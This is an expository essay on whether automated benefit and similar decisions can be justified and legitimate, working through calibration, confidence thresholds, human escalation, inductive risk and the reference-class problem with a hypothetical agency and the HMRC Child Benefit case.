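# Justifying Automated Decisions under Uncertainty: Statistical Confidence and Legitimacy

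## An automated decision and the two questions it raises

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, wholly or in part. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) gives university admissions, pre-trial detention, the screening of job applicants, immigration and healthcare recommendations as examples. Public bodies also use such systems to check who qualifies for a benefit. Many of these systems use a predictive model, fitted to records of past cases, to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, or how likely a claimant is to be receiving money she is not entitled to. The institution then acts on the estimate.

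The institution knows from the start that some of the estimates will be wrong, which raises the question of what it owes the people it misjudges. One answer is that it owes them care in advance, which means letting the machine act only when it is very likely to be right and leaving the other cases to a person. Much current engineering aims to make this approach work. Many philosophers and lawyers think the answer is incomplete, though their reasons differ considerably.

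### The agency and its numbers

A hypothetical benefits agency has 10,000 claims to check for overclaims, which are claims for money the claimant is not entitled to. Software estimates the probability that each claim is an overclaim. If the probability is above 0.9, the agency stops payment automatically. If it is between 0.5 and 0.9, a caseworker reads the file and decides. The agency pays all other claims without further inquiry.

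In this batch, 200 claims score above 0.9, and their mean score is 0.95. If the probabilities are sound, about 190 of the 200 are overclaims and about ten are not (200 × 0.05 = 10). Those ten people lose money that the agency owed them, and nobody knows which ten they are because the scores cannot identify them. Cen and Raghavan (2022) observe in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that a decision-maker who could identify a rule's exceptions beforehand would correct the rule for them and would then not need a data-driven aid.

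A *decision subject* is a person about whom the agency decides. Her *score* is the probability attached to her claim, and a *threshold* is a score at which the agency's treatment of her changes. The agency has two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes the usual method, which is to summarise what is known about a case in a single risk score and then decide by comparing the score with a threshold. The choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is.

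There are two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a case wrongly marked as having some property, here an entitled claimant treated as an overclaimer. If the agency stops her payment, that is a *wrong stop*. A *false negative* is the reverse, here an overclaim that the agency keeps paying. "Positive" does not imply approval. When the task is to find risky people, the positive class is often the unwelcome one, and *Classification* notes that this frequently causes confusion.

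How bad the agency's record sounds depends on the denominator of its error rate. Ten wrong stops are one in a thousand of the 10,000 claims, but one in twenty of the 200 stops. The *false positive rate*, in the technical sense, divides the wrong stops by the number of people who were not overclaiming, so it is close to one in a thousand if most claimants are honest. For somebody who has just lost her payment, one in twenty is the figure that matters, because she already knows she is among the 200.

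The count of ten depends on *calibration*. Scores are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that nine in ten claims scored 0.9 are overclaims, as are one in five of those scored 0.2. Formally, if Y = 1 for an overclaim and R is the score, then P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r for every value r. An agency can check this by fully investigating a batch of old claims and comparing the results with the scores. The check gives an expected error rate for the next batch, but doesn't identify the people who will be wrongly stopped. The actual number of errors will also vary. Even with perfectly calibrated scores, one batch of 200 stops might contain seven wrong ones and the next thirteen. If the scores are badly calibrated, the count has no basis. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, warns that overconfident models fail silently on hard cases. An agency with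 such a model could be stopping fifty entitled people while its records showed a mean score of 0.95.

*Confidence* is the probability that the system's answer is right, whichever answer it gives. It is easily mistaken for the score. For yes-or-no questions, *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) computes confidence as the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the score. Claims scored 0.95 and 0.05 therefore have the same confidence, 0.95, but in opposite answers.

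*Escalation* means sending a case to a human instead of deciding it automatically. The agency escalates a claim scored 0.85, at a confidence of 0.85, but pays a claim scored 0.45 without review, at a confidence of only 0.55. It therefore does not simply escalate whenever confidence is low. This lopsided band makes sense if stopping an entitled person's money is a worse mistake than paying an overclaim. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a study of content moderation, similarly recommends that a deployer with calibrated probabilities escalate by the expected cost of a wrong automatic action, for which raw confidence is at best a stand-in.

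Real agencies can do much worse than this one. In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, began a large exercise to find people still drawing Child Benefit after moving abroad, using Home Office travel records. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries by October, suspended payment as it opened each one, and asked the claimants for evidence that they lived in the UK. In a pilot the year before, staff had first checked payroll records for signs that a claimant was still working in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC dropped this check for the rollout, largely because it was short of experienced staff. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), later told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that about 14,400 of some 23,700 closed cases involved eligible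 claimants.

That is three in five, compared with one in twenty at the invented agency. The comparison is rough, since HMRC worked from data matches and later reinstated the eligible claimants with back payments. But the National Audit Office also found that HMRC had not duly considered how much risk it was willing to accept, a failure that an engineer would condemn as readily as a philosopher. The invented agency is a harder test because it has avoided such obvious mistakes.

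### Two questions about one decision

One question is whether the agency's policy is *statistically sound*, meaning that it follows from well-estimated probabilities and a stated weighing of errors. This question is about the 10,000 claims as a group, so an auditor could answer it without meeting any of the claimants.

One of the ten asks instead whether the agency can justify to her what it did, and whether it was entitled to decide the matter at all. A decision is *justifiable to a person* when it is supported by reasons that she could not reasonably reject, whether or not she accepts them. The second question is about *legitimacy*, the moral entitlement to make decisions about others, including decisions that turn out to be wrong. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) distinguishes legitimacy from good results with its own benefits example, in which a system classifies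 claims correctly but the people affected have no meaningful way to challenge the rule. It argues that explanation, human review and means of redress would still be necessary if AI became more reliable, because legitimacy involves more than correcting errors.

A decision can be sound even if whoever makes it is not entitled to make it. Suppose that a private data firm, with no contract and no legal authority, gets into the agency's payment system and runs a better model there. It stops 200 payments, only two of them wrongly. Its error rate is much lower than the agency's, but it had no right to stop anyone's payments, and the 198 overclaimers can object to that as much as the other two people can. Stone and Mittelstadt make the same point with an example about a friend's finances. Someone who invests well, and who cares about a friend who spends impulsively, might make better decisions about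 the friend's money than the friend does, but she still has no right to make them.

Suppose the law appoints a caseworker to decide claims. She is honest and follows the procedure, but one in eight of the payments she stops should have continued, more than double the agency's error rate. The claimants ought to get her mistakes reversed, but the decisions are still hers to make, just as bail is a matter for "Magistrate Smith, and not Joe", in Stone and Mittelstadt's phrase. They add that constraints on power usually leave some latitude for human fallibility. Presumably that latitude has limits, and an official who was wrong half the time, or who did not open the files, could not justify her decisions by citing her appointment.

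Some theorists, as Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge, do not separate entitlement from good results so cleanly. They hold that power is legitimate when it achieves the right ends in a way that no feasible alternative could improve on. On that view, the data firm's record counts in its favour, and the case against it has to rest on something else, perhaps on what unaccountable firms would do next. That reply has some force, but it also implies that the error rate for one batch of claims does not settle who may decide them.

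### The position under test

The view at issue is that the agency should set a higher confidence threshold for automated action when an error would do more harm, and should send doubtful cases to people. On this view, if the agency does both and its scores are calibrated, it owes nothing further to anyone, including the ten.

The agency has good reasons for this rule. Every way of deciding 10,000 claims produces errors. Caseworkers who read all of them would also stop payments to some entitled people, quite possibly more than ten, and would take far longer. An agency that stopped nobody would go on paying 190 overclaims out of public money. The agency also took the harm of a wrong stop into account, which is why automatic stops begin at 0.9 rather than 0.5. Caseworkers' time is limited too, and it is better spent on a claim scored 0.6 than on one scored 0.98, because reading the file is far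 more likely to change the result. So if one of the ten complains, the agency can tell her that it chose the rule before it knew how anyone's claim would score, that it gave heavy weight to her interest in being paid, and that any other rule would also have failed somebody.

Engineers can now make part of this promise quite exact. Zhang and colleagues describe a pipeline that accepts the machine's answer only when the machine's confidence exceeds a calibrated threshold. Otherwise a person supplies the final answer, which also helps improve the model. The pipeline sends some further cases to a person because the answers would be informative. They call a system safe when its risk of error is below a tolerance that the user specifies. In experiments on four datasets, covering language, vision, driving and robotics, they report that the pipeline made 25 to 81% fewer queries to people than the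 methods they compared it with.

The guarantee has limits that matter for the ten. It holds on average over cases, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular decision is correct. The user chooses the tolerance, and proving that errors stay below 5% doesn't show that 5% is acceptable when an error means a lost income. The analysis also assumes that the human reviewer is always right. These limits are not flaws in the paper as engineering, but the claim that an agency running such a system owes nothing further is a moral one and needs a separate defence.

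That step can be challenged at several points. *Classification* cautions against reading a calibrated score as an individual probability, since calibration describes everyone who received that score as a group and gives no information about any one member's outcome. A related worry, familiar from the law of evidence, is that a group frequency, however high, may be the wrong kind of ground for acting against one member. Cen and Raghavan hold that when the risk of harm is high, a decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception to the rule and inflict the harm only once sufficiently confident that she is not. Reasonable people can also disagree about the threshold, because they differ over how to trade one kind of error against the other, and someone needs the authority to impose an answer on the rest.

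Other critics look at what happens after the decision. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people subject to power need reasons they can understand and evaluate, and that opacity is a defect of legitimacy whatever the system's measured accuracy. A list of the features that raised a claimant's score would not be enough by itself, because it would only explain how the decision came about. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), following earlier work, distinguishes such an explanation from a justification, which gives the reasons that make the decision acceptable. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) points out that a claimant's lawyer can cross-examine an official but not an algorithm, and that without access to testing the claimant cannot probe the reasoning behind her score.

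The comparison with human error also favours the agency less than it seems to. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the same textbook, argues that in most high-stakes settings machines replace bureaucracies, not just fallible and opaque human minds. Bureaucracies often have procedures that let people challenge and correct a decision. A model that matches the caseworkers' error rate may still leave claimants worse off if those procedures disappear along with the caseworkers.

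No caseworker opens the files of the ten people whom the system gets wrong before their money stops. Escalation sends caseworkers the claims scored between 0.5 and 0.9, and each of the ten scored higher.

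## Confidence thresholds and the weighing of errors

Whether anyone should have opened those ten files depends on how much it costs to read a file and how bad a wrong stop is. Decision theory, the study of choice when outcomes are uncertain, has a method for turning such judgements into thresholds. The decision-maker assigns a loss to each possible mistake, multiplies it by that mistake's probability, and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. For suitable losses, this method yields exactly the two thresholds the agency uses.

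### The threshold without review

Suppose at first that the agency has no caseworkers, so it must either stop a payment or continue it. Let p be the score, C_FP the cost of a wrong stop and C_FN the cost of a missed overclaim. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the agency stops the payment, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it pays, its expected loss is p × C_FN. Stopping is the better choice when

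(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two errors' weights, so the agency can give a missed overclaim a weight of 1. If a wrong stop has a weight of 5, the threshold is 5/6, or 0.833. It would be 0.5 if the two errors were equally bad, and 0.952 if a wrong stop had a weight of 20.

The formula applies equally when missed cases are considered worse than false alarms. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) uses it for problems such as fraud, disease and equipment failure, and weights a missed case ten times as heavily as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 0.09. If a benefits agency used those weights, it would stop payments to people who, at the threshold, were ten times as likely to be entitled as not, even if its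 scores were perfectly calibrated.

### The option of review

If the agency has caseworkers again, the system can decline to decide a case and leave it to them. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, traces the theory of this option to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a classifier should decline to answer if declining also carries a loss. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out Chow's rule for yes-or-no questions where either error carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of c. The system answers yes if p is above 1 − c, answers no if p is below c, and declines in between. With c = 0.2, it declines from 0.2 to 0.8. Above 0.8 the exact value doesn't affect the decision, so the agency treats a claimant scored 0.91 the same as one scored 0.99, although the first is nine times as likely to be entitled.

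When the two errors have different losses, each end of the band needs its own calculation. Let a review have a loss of r = 0.5, and suppose for now that the caseworker never makes a mistake. Paying has a lower expected loss than reviewing when p × 1 < 0.5, so the agency should pay below 0.5. Stopping has a lower expected loss than reviewing when 5 × (1 − p) < 0.5, so it should stop above 0.9. Between those scores, a caseworker should read the file.

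Anyone who knows the two thresholds and trusts the caseworkers' judgment can also infer how heavily each error is weighed against the cost of a review. A band from 0.5 to 0.9 makes sense only if a wrong stop is ten times as bad as the cost of a review and five times as bad as a missed overclaim. An agency that chose these thresholds because they were round numbers has still acted as if it weighed the errors this way.

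The weights also explain why nobody read the ten files. Reading all 200 files above 0.9 would count as 200 × 0.5 = 100, while the ten wrong stops it would prevent count as 10 × 5 = 50. On those figures, the agency is right not to read them. Reading all 200 would be justified only if a wrong stop counted more than 10.

The 5 is presumably an average, too. A wrong stop is a nuisance to a claimant with savings, but a claimant without savings may lose her home. If the agency counted the error at 20 for people with no savings, it would stop their payments automatically only above 0.975, and a caseworker would read the file of someone in that group who scored 0.95. Some of the ten may therefore have lost their payments because the agency used one weight for everybody. Decision theory doesn't require a single weight, although finding out who has savings also takes resources.

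In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) fix the number of cases that people can review and look for the pair of thresholds that makes the best use of those reviews. If both errors are equally serious, an automatic decision goes wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. A faultless review is then most useful at 0.5, so people should review the cases nearest to that score. With the agency's weights, the loss that a review prevents is the smaller of p and 5 × (1 − p), which is greatest at 0.833. A caseworker with time for only one file should therefore choose one scored 0.83 over one scored 0.5, even though the machine's confidence is much higher at 0.83. If caseworkers can read only half the files in the band, the agency has to narrow the band as though r, the loss assigned to a review, were larger than 0.5.

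Muric and Minton assume perfect reviewers. Singh and colleagues add a term for reviewers who err, and it changes the answer a good deal. Suppose the caseworker gets one claim in ten wrong, whether or not it is an overclaim, and her mistakes cost the same as the machine's. A review then costs

0.5 + 0.1 × [5 × (1 − p) + p] = 1 − 0.4p.

Paying has a lower expected loss than this when the score is below 1/1.4 (about 0.714), and stopping has a lower expected loss when the score is above 4/4.6 (about 0.870). The table gives the expected losses for six scores.

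| Score | Stop | Pay | Faultless review | Review with one error in ten | Best action, faultless reviewer | Best action, reviewer who errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.75 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.82 | Pay | Pay |
| 0.60 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.76 | Review | Pay |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Review | Review |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.66 | Review | Review |
| 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.65 | Review | Stop |
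| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.62 | Stop | Stop |

The band shrinks from both sides, with different results for the people in it. Claimants scored between 0.5 and 0.714 now get their money without a review. Claimants scored between 0.870 and 0.9 lose theirs without one, because caseworkers are unreliable. If caseworkers erred more than one time in five, the band would disappear altogether and no claim would be worth escalating. An agency that kept its thresholds at 0.5 and 0.9 despite a one-in-ten error rate would be acting as though a wrong stop counted only about 3.9 and a review about 0.26. So the thresholds alone do not reveal the weights, and an agency that has never measured its caseworkers' errors doesn't really know what weights it is applying. (How caseworkers err once they have seen the machine's score is a separate matter, for the section on human escalation.)

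### How much the machine can decide

Many engineers fix either the share of cases the machine will decide, called *coverage*, or the error rate they will tolerate among those cases, and study how one changes with the other. This approach, *selective classification*, lets them avoid specifying how bad each mistake is. *Selective risk* is the average loss on the cases the machine decides, which equals the error rate if all errors count equally. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and should also lower selective risk.

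*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that, for a given classifier and coverage, the best policy is for the machine to keep every case whose expected loss is below some cut-off and hand over every case above it. If many cases fall exactly on the cut-off, the machine keeps each of them with whatever probability gives the required coverage. Two people with identical scores could then be treated differently by chance, which doesn't make the policy statistically worse but might be hard to explain to the person treated less favourably.

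A plain error rate gives every mistake the same weight, so choosing one does not avoid the weighing of errors. If 2% of claims were overclaims, a program that paid every claim would have an error rate of 2% and would never find an overclaim. Singh and colleagues found a similar problem with *conformal prediction*, a technique that returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the right one is in the set for, say, 90% of cases. One of their datasets records truck components, 1.7% of which had failed. With some models, the technique met its 90% target overall, but its sets contained the right answer for fewer than 1% of the failed components. Computing a separate guarantee for each class raised that figure to about 90%.

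Doku's hospital experiment shows how steep the trade-off can be. Software assigned each of 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patient records, to one of twelve care pathways. The imagined use was prior authorisation, in which an insurer approves treatment in advance. The system would process stays above the confidence threshold automatically, and clinicians would review the rest. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

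| Confidence threshold | Share decided automatically | Accuracy on that share | Wrong automatic decisions, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% | 6,520 |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% | 820 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% | 110 |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% | 20 |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% | 1 |

To match the 95% accuracy of the invented agency's stops, the hospital system could decide somewhere between 90 and 300 of the 10,000 stays, and people would have to handle the rest. Doku considers 86% plausible for low-risk confirmations, where a mistake does little harm, and describes 98.6% as approaching what fully automatic clinical decisions would need. These figures don't predict how much a benefits agency could automate, because the software was right only about a third of the time to begin with, the pathways were groupings it had extracted from the records, and Doku tested everything on past data. A stronger model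 facing a yes-or-no question could decide far more. Still, the experiment shows that a high threshold can leave most of the work to people.

Even much stronger systems still need people to review many of their answers. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 16 AI systems 750 clinical audits, such as establishing whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence, and the study counted answers below a threshold as going to a clinician. The target was for the whole process, including human review, to be right at least 76% of the time. Fourteen systems met it with people reviewing between 21% and 68% of the cases. Another met it only by sending every case to a person, and the last failed the statistical test.

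The reliability of the whole process is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers and h is the reviewers' success rate. Chatrath and colleagues did not measure h. They assumed it was 0.9, and since no system's accepted answers were as reliable as that, no threshold could lift the whole process above 90%. A target of 95% would have been out of reach however good the threshold.

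They also found that a system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it can safely decide. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of the cases used to set the thresholds. But to meet the target, 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases needed review, compared with 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Across the 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. An agency that buys the most accurate model may therefore escalate more claims than one that buys a slightly less accurate model whose confidence is a better guide to its errors.

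Strict targets are also hard to verify. *ThinkJev* (2026), a study of calibrated decisions by language models, chose thresholds on one set of cases and checked them on another. With a target of at most 5% errors, one model could answer 24.5% of the decisions and got 3.9% of those wrong. Another, with a 10% target, got 10.5% of its answers wrong. At a 1% target, none of the three Qwen3.5 models could answer anything. Part of the difficulty is that passing the test at this level takes at least about 300 accepted groups of cases, all free of errors. A system with a true error rate of 1% would still produce an error-free run of that length about one time in twenty, so a shorter run would be weak evidence that the rate is below 1%.

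All these methods assume that higher confidence goes with fewer errors. Doku's theorem shows that accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate, on average, than the cases above it. This condition can fail when the world changes. In a test on film ratings, Doku trained a model on early ratings, tested it on later ones, and based confidence on how much data the model had about each viewer and film. Setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the average error from 1.027 to 1.021, but setting aside 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than using every prediction. The system was confident about viewers it had plenty of data on, even when their tastes had since changed. Updating the thresholds on recent data did not help, because the data counts contained no information about whose tastes had changed. Measuring disagreement among several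 models worked much better, though not perfectly.

Doku acknowledges that the evidence for this failure comes mainly from one dataset. Still, a benefits agency could easily have the same problem. If the rules for couples changed, software trained on old claims might assign its highest confidence to long-documented couples, to whom the old pattern no longer applied. It would score them above 0.9, so their cases would not be escalated.

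### Learning to defer

Selective classification ranks cases by how likely the machine is to err, but ignores the chance that the person who receives the case will do worse. *Learning to defer* accounts for this. Doku credits Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag with treating it as a joint problem, in which engineers train the predictor together with the rule for passing cases on, using an explicit model of how well the human expert performs.

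Suppose two claims are each scored 0.85. For either claim, stopping the payment has an expected loss of 0.75, and paying has an expected loss of 0.85. One claim concerns rent, and caseworkers get one rent claim in twenty wrong. Reviewing it has an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.58, so the agency should escalate it. The other involves foreign pension records, which caseworkers misread three times in ten. Reviewing that claim has an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.98, so the agency should stop the payment without a review.

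The agency has used its reviewers sensibly, but the claimant with the pension has lost her money without a hearing because the agency's staff are bad at cases like hers. She could fairly reply that the agency should train them. The method takes the caseworkers' competence as given, just as the threshold formula takes the costs as given. It also needs records of caseworkers' errors on each kind of claim, which an agency can get only by investigating its caseworkers' decisions as carefully as the machine's. Even with such records, Muric and Minton note, finding the best combination of predictor and deferral rule has been proved computationally intractable in general, including for simple linear models.

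### When the score itself is uncertain

So far each claim has had a single score, but sometimes the agency can justify only a range, perhaps because few past claims resemble the current one. Suppose the probability of an overclaim is between 0.80 and 0.95, and no caseworker is available. The threshold without review, 0.833, falls inside that range.

One natural response is to use the midpoint, 0.875. Stopping the payment then has an expected loss of 5 × 0.125 = 0.625, and paying has an expected loss of 0.875, so the agency should stop the payment. A more cautious response is to choose the action with the smaller worst-case expected loss. For stopping, the worst case is a probability of 0.80, which gives an expected loss of 5 × 0.20 = 1.0. For paying, it is a probability of 0.95, which gives an expected loss of 0.95, so under this rule the agency should pay. Both calculations use the same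 evidence and weights, so the choice of rule decides whether the claimant gets her money.

Each rule has some merit. Expected loss is linear in p, so if the agency can spread its belief over the range in some reasonable way, only the average matters and the width is irrelevant. But the agency may have no good reason to spread its belief evenly, or in any other particular way. The worst-case rule doesn't need such a reason, but it is very sensitive to the ends of the range. If the lower end had been 0.82 instead of 0.80, the worst expected loss from stopping would have been 0.90 and the rule would have favoured stopping. It seems odd for somebody's income to depend on a difference of 0.02 in a bound that the agency probably had to guess.

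A third rule minimises the largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between an action's loss and the loss from the best action. If the agency stops and the probability is 0.80, it loses 1.0 where paying would have lost 0.80, a regret of 0.20. If it pays and the probability is 0.95, it loses 0.95 where stopping would have lost 0.25, a regret of 0.70. This rule favours stopping, even though it too looks only at extremes, so "being cautious" does not determine a single answer either.

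If the caseworker never made mistakes, review would carry a loss of 0.5 wherever in the range the true probability lies, and all three rules would recommend it. If she errs one time in ten, the rules partly disagree again. At the midpoint, review has a loss of 0.65, slightly more than stopping, but the worst-case rule still favours review, with a loss of 0.68. The policy of sending doubtful cases to people therefore needs some account of what makes a case doubtful, and a range that straddles a threshold may need different treatment from a precise score near it.

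### Values in the choice of a threshold

Every calculation in this section began with costs that somebody had chosen. Philosophers of science have argued for decades that such a choice is unavoidable. *Inductive risk* is the risk of error accepted when one acts on a conclusion that the evidence does not make certain, and the classic statement of the argument is Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. It runs roughly as follows:

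1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Therefore scientists, in their work as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. We should want much more confidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill people. Rudner adds that the conventional significance levels of statistics have no special authority. A researcher who tests at the 5% level has accepted a certain risk of error, whether or not she thought about it.

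The agency's version replaces the scientist's hypothesis with the hypothesis that a particular claim is an overclaim. Premises 2 and 3 are hard to deny. The threshold formula expresses premise 4 in symbols, with p on one side and the costs on the other. Setting the costs requires a value judgement, even though, as a statistician may object, the threshold follows mathematically once they are known.

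Leaving the software on its default setting still involves a judgement about how bad each error is. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) discusses a diagnostic algorithm that predicts prostate cancer when its estimate reaches 0.5. By the formula, 0.5 is the right threshold for treatment only if an unnecessary treatment is exactly as bad as a missed cancer. The paper also suggests that high stakes can affect how much evidence one needs, as well as where to set the threshold. A 75% estimate for terminal cancer might call for more tests, or more reliable ones, than a 75% estimate for flu. The agency would then need to ask how much evidence produced a score of 0.95, as well as whether 0.95 is high enough.

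Critics attack the first premise. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave other people to act on it. This division of labour is attractive because one probability may serve several decisions. An agency might sensibly open an inquiry at a probability of 0.3 and stop a payment only at 0.9, and a report that said only "overclaim" would be useless for at least one of those purposes. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) similarly says that medical AI should not report only the most likely label. Its proposed safeguards include a check that labels cannot silently turn into recorded facts.

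Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists need only assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept them. He argued that determining that a hypothesis has probability p means accepting the further hypothesis that its probability is p, which also requires a value judgement. But someone can report an estimate, together with her doubts about it, without treating it as settled. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but defends a version of his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions.

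The agency's case does not depend on who is right in that dispute. A software supplier can follow Jeffrey's advice and deliver scores without thresholds, but the agency cannot, because each claimant either receives her money at the end of the month or doesn't. Paying while it decides is also an action, with an expected loss of p. Jeffrey's reply moves the value judgement from the supplier to the agency but does not remove the need for it. The move is probably an improvement, since officials answer to the public in ways that suppliers usually do not.

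The scores themselves also depend on such judgements. Heather Douglas's 2000 paper, the usual modern reference, extended the argument to choices researchers make before accepting a final hypothesis, such as how to classify ambiguous evidence. The agency's model learned from past claims that investigators had marked as overclaims or not. If they marked every doubtful file as an overclaim, the model will give higher scores to similar claims today, and checking the scores against those same marks will not reveal the problem. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument to an even earlier step, concluding whether people's life outcomes are predictable. Wrongly concluding that they are unpredictable could leave governments with less effective policies, while the opposite error could inflate expectations of algorithms and harm the people the policies were meant to help.

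Rudner thought objectivity was still possible, but that it required scientists to be precise about value judgements they had been making haphazardly. The agency could meet that demand by publishing its three numbers, 5, 1 and 0.5, with its reasons for them. A claimant scored 0.95 would then have specific numbers to dispute. If she persuaded the agency that a wrong stop was more than ten times as bad as a missed overclaim, its own rule would require a caseworker to read her file.

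## What a probability says about one person

A claimant scored 0.95 might accept the agency's weights and still dispute the score. If she knows she was entitled to the money, she can fairly ask in what sense there was a 95% probability that she wasn't. Calibration gives her only a partial answer, that 95% of the claims with her score are overclaims. Her claim got that score because of how this particular software sorts people, and other software, equally well calibrated, might have scored it differently.

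### The reference-class problem

Suppose the agency tries two models on its old claims, and both give scores that match the frequency of overclaiming. The first sorts claimants by their bank records. Of 400 past claimants with regular undeclared deposits, 380 were overclaiming, so it scores everyone with such deposits 0.95. The second sorts claimants by household circumstances. Of 50 past claimants who looked after a disabled relative, 30 were overclaiming, so it scores carers 0.60.

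Now a carer with undeclared deposits makes a claim. The agency stops her payment if it uses the bank model, and has a caseworker read her file if it uses the household model. Both models' frequencies are correct. The agency looks for past claimants who were carers with undeclared deposits, but finds only four, two of whom were overclaiming, and four people are too few to give a reliable rate.

A person belongs to many classes, and a property can have a different frequency in each. The frequencies alone do not determine which of them is her probability of having the property. This is the *reference-class problem*. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) traces it to the philosophers John Venn and Hans Reichenbach and shows that checking calibration group by group does not remove it. In Hu's example, a risk tool gives a score of 8 to people in eight groups of equal size, defined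 by race, age and sex. One of these people is Emily, a white woman aged 20.

| Class of people scored 8 | Share with the predicted outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| White people aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

An auditor would find the tool calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, yet Emily's 8 could stand for 80%, 70% or 67.5%. Hu disputes the common claim that calibration within groups makes a score "mean the same thing" for members of different groups. That would require calibration within every group a person belongs to, which only a perfect predictor can achieve, because for any other predictor one can define a group made up of the people it got wrong. At the agency, the ten wrongly stopped claimants form such a group. They all scored above 0.9 and none was overclaiming, so the model is miscalibrated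 for them. It would be unfair to call the model badly built for that reason, because nobody can identify these claimants beforehand.

An old response is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That rule doesn't work for the carer, because the class of carers with undeclared deposits is too small to provide reliable statistics, and neither of the two larger classes contains the other. Rudolf Carnap recommended using all of one's evidence, which implies that the agency should take into account that she is a carer. But the agency can't derive a probability from that recommendation when hardly anyone like her has claimed before.

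Another response is to treat the probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this does not help, because versions of every major interpretation of probability, including the subjectivist one, face the same difficulty. Some versions escape it, but Hájek thinks they leave it obscure why probability should guide anyone's actions. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point against a proposal that doctors should treat probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients, arguing that the doctor still has to decide which objective considerations matter. Likewise, an official who is 95% sure about the carer needs a reason for having looked at her deposits and not at her caring.

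*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that there isn't really a problem, because different prediction methods are calibrated on different sets of people and one can choose a method that is calibrated on the sets of interest. This is sensible advice for an agency with 10,000 claims to process, since it replaces a puzzle about true probabilities with a choice that the agency can state and defend. But the carer may ask who decides which sets are of interest, since she cares about calibration on carers and an auditor may care about regions and types of benefit instead.

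The relaxed view also rules out some promises that institutions like to make. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) considers the idea that an insurance premium is fair when it equals the customer's own expected claims. An insurer can estimate the risk for people born in the same year as the customer, or for men, and will get different figures. Nobody can observe the customer's own risk, so nobody can test whether the premium is fair in this sense. An agency's promise to treat each claimant according to her own true probability of overclaiming would be just as impossible to check.

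Engineers can improve on choosing one class by using *multicalibration*, which adjusts a single model until it matches the frequencies in a large collection of overlapping classes. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) point out in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that two such models can fit all the classes equally well and still disagree widely about individuals. When the disagreement affects many people, engineers can use it to find and correct errors. Suppose two models disagree about 300 claims, with average scores of 0.95 and 0.60. The agency investigates all 300 and finds 240 overclaims, or 80%. Both models were wrong about this class, so engineers can correct them both, look for the next large disagreement, and continue until few are left.

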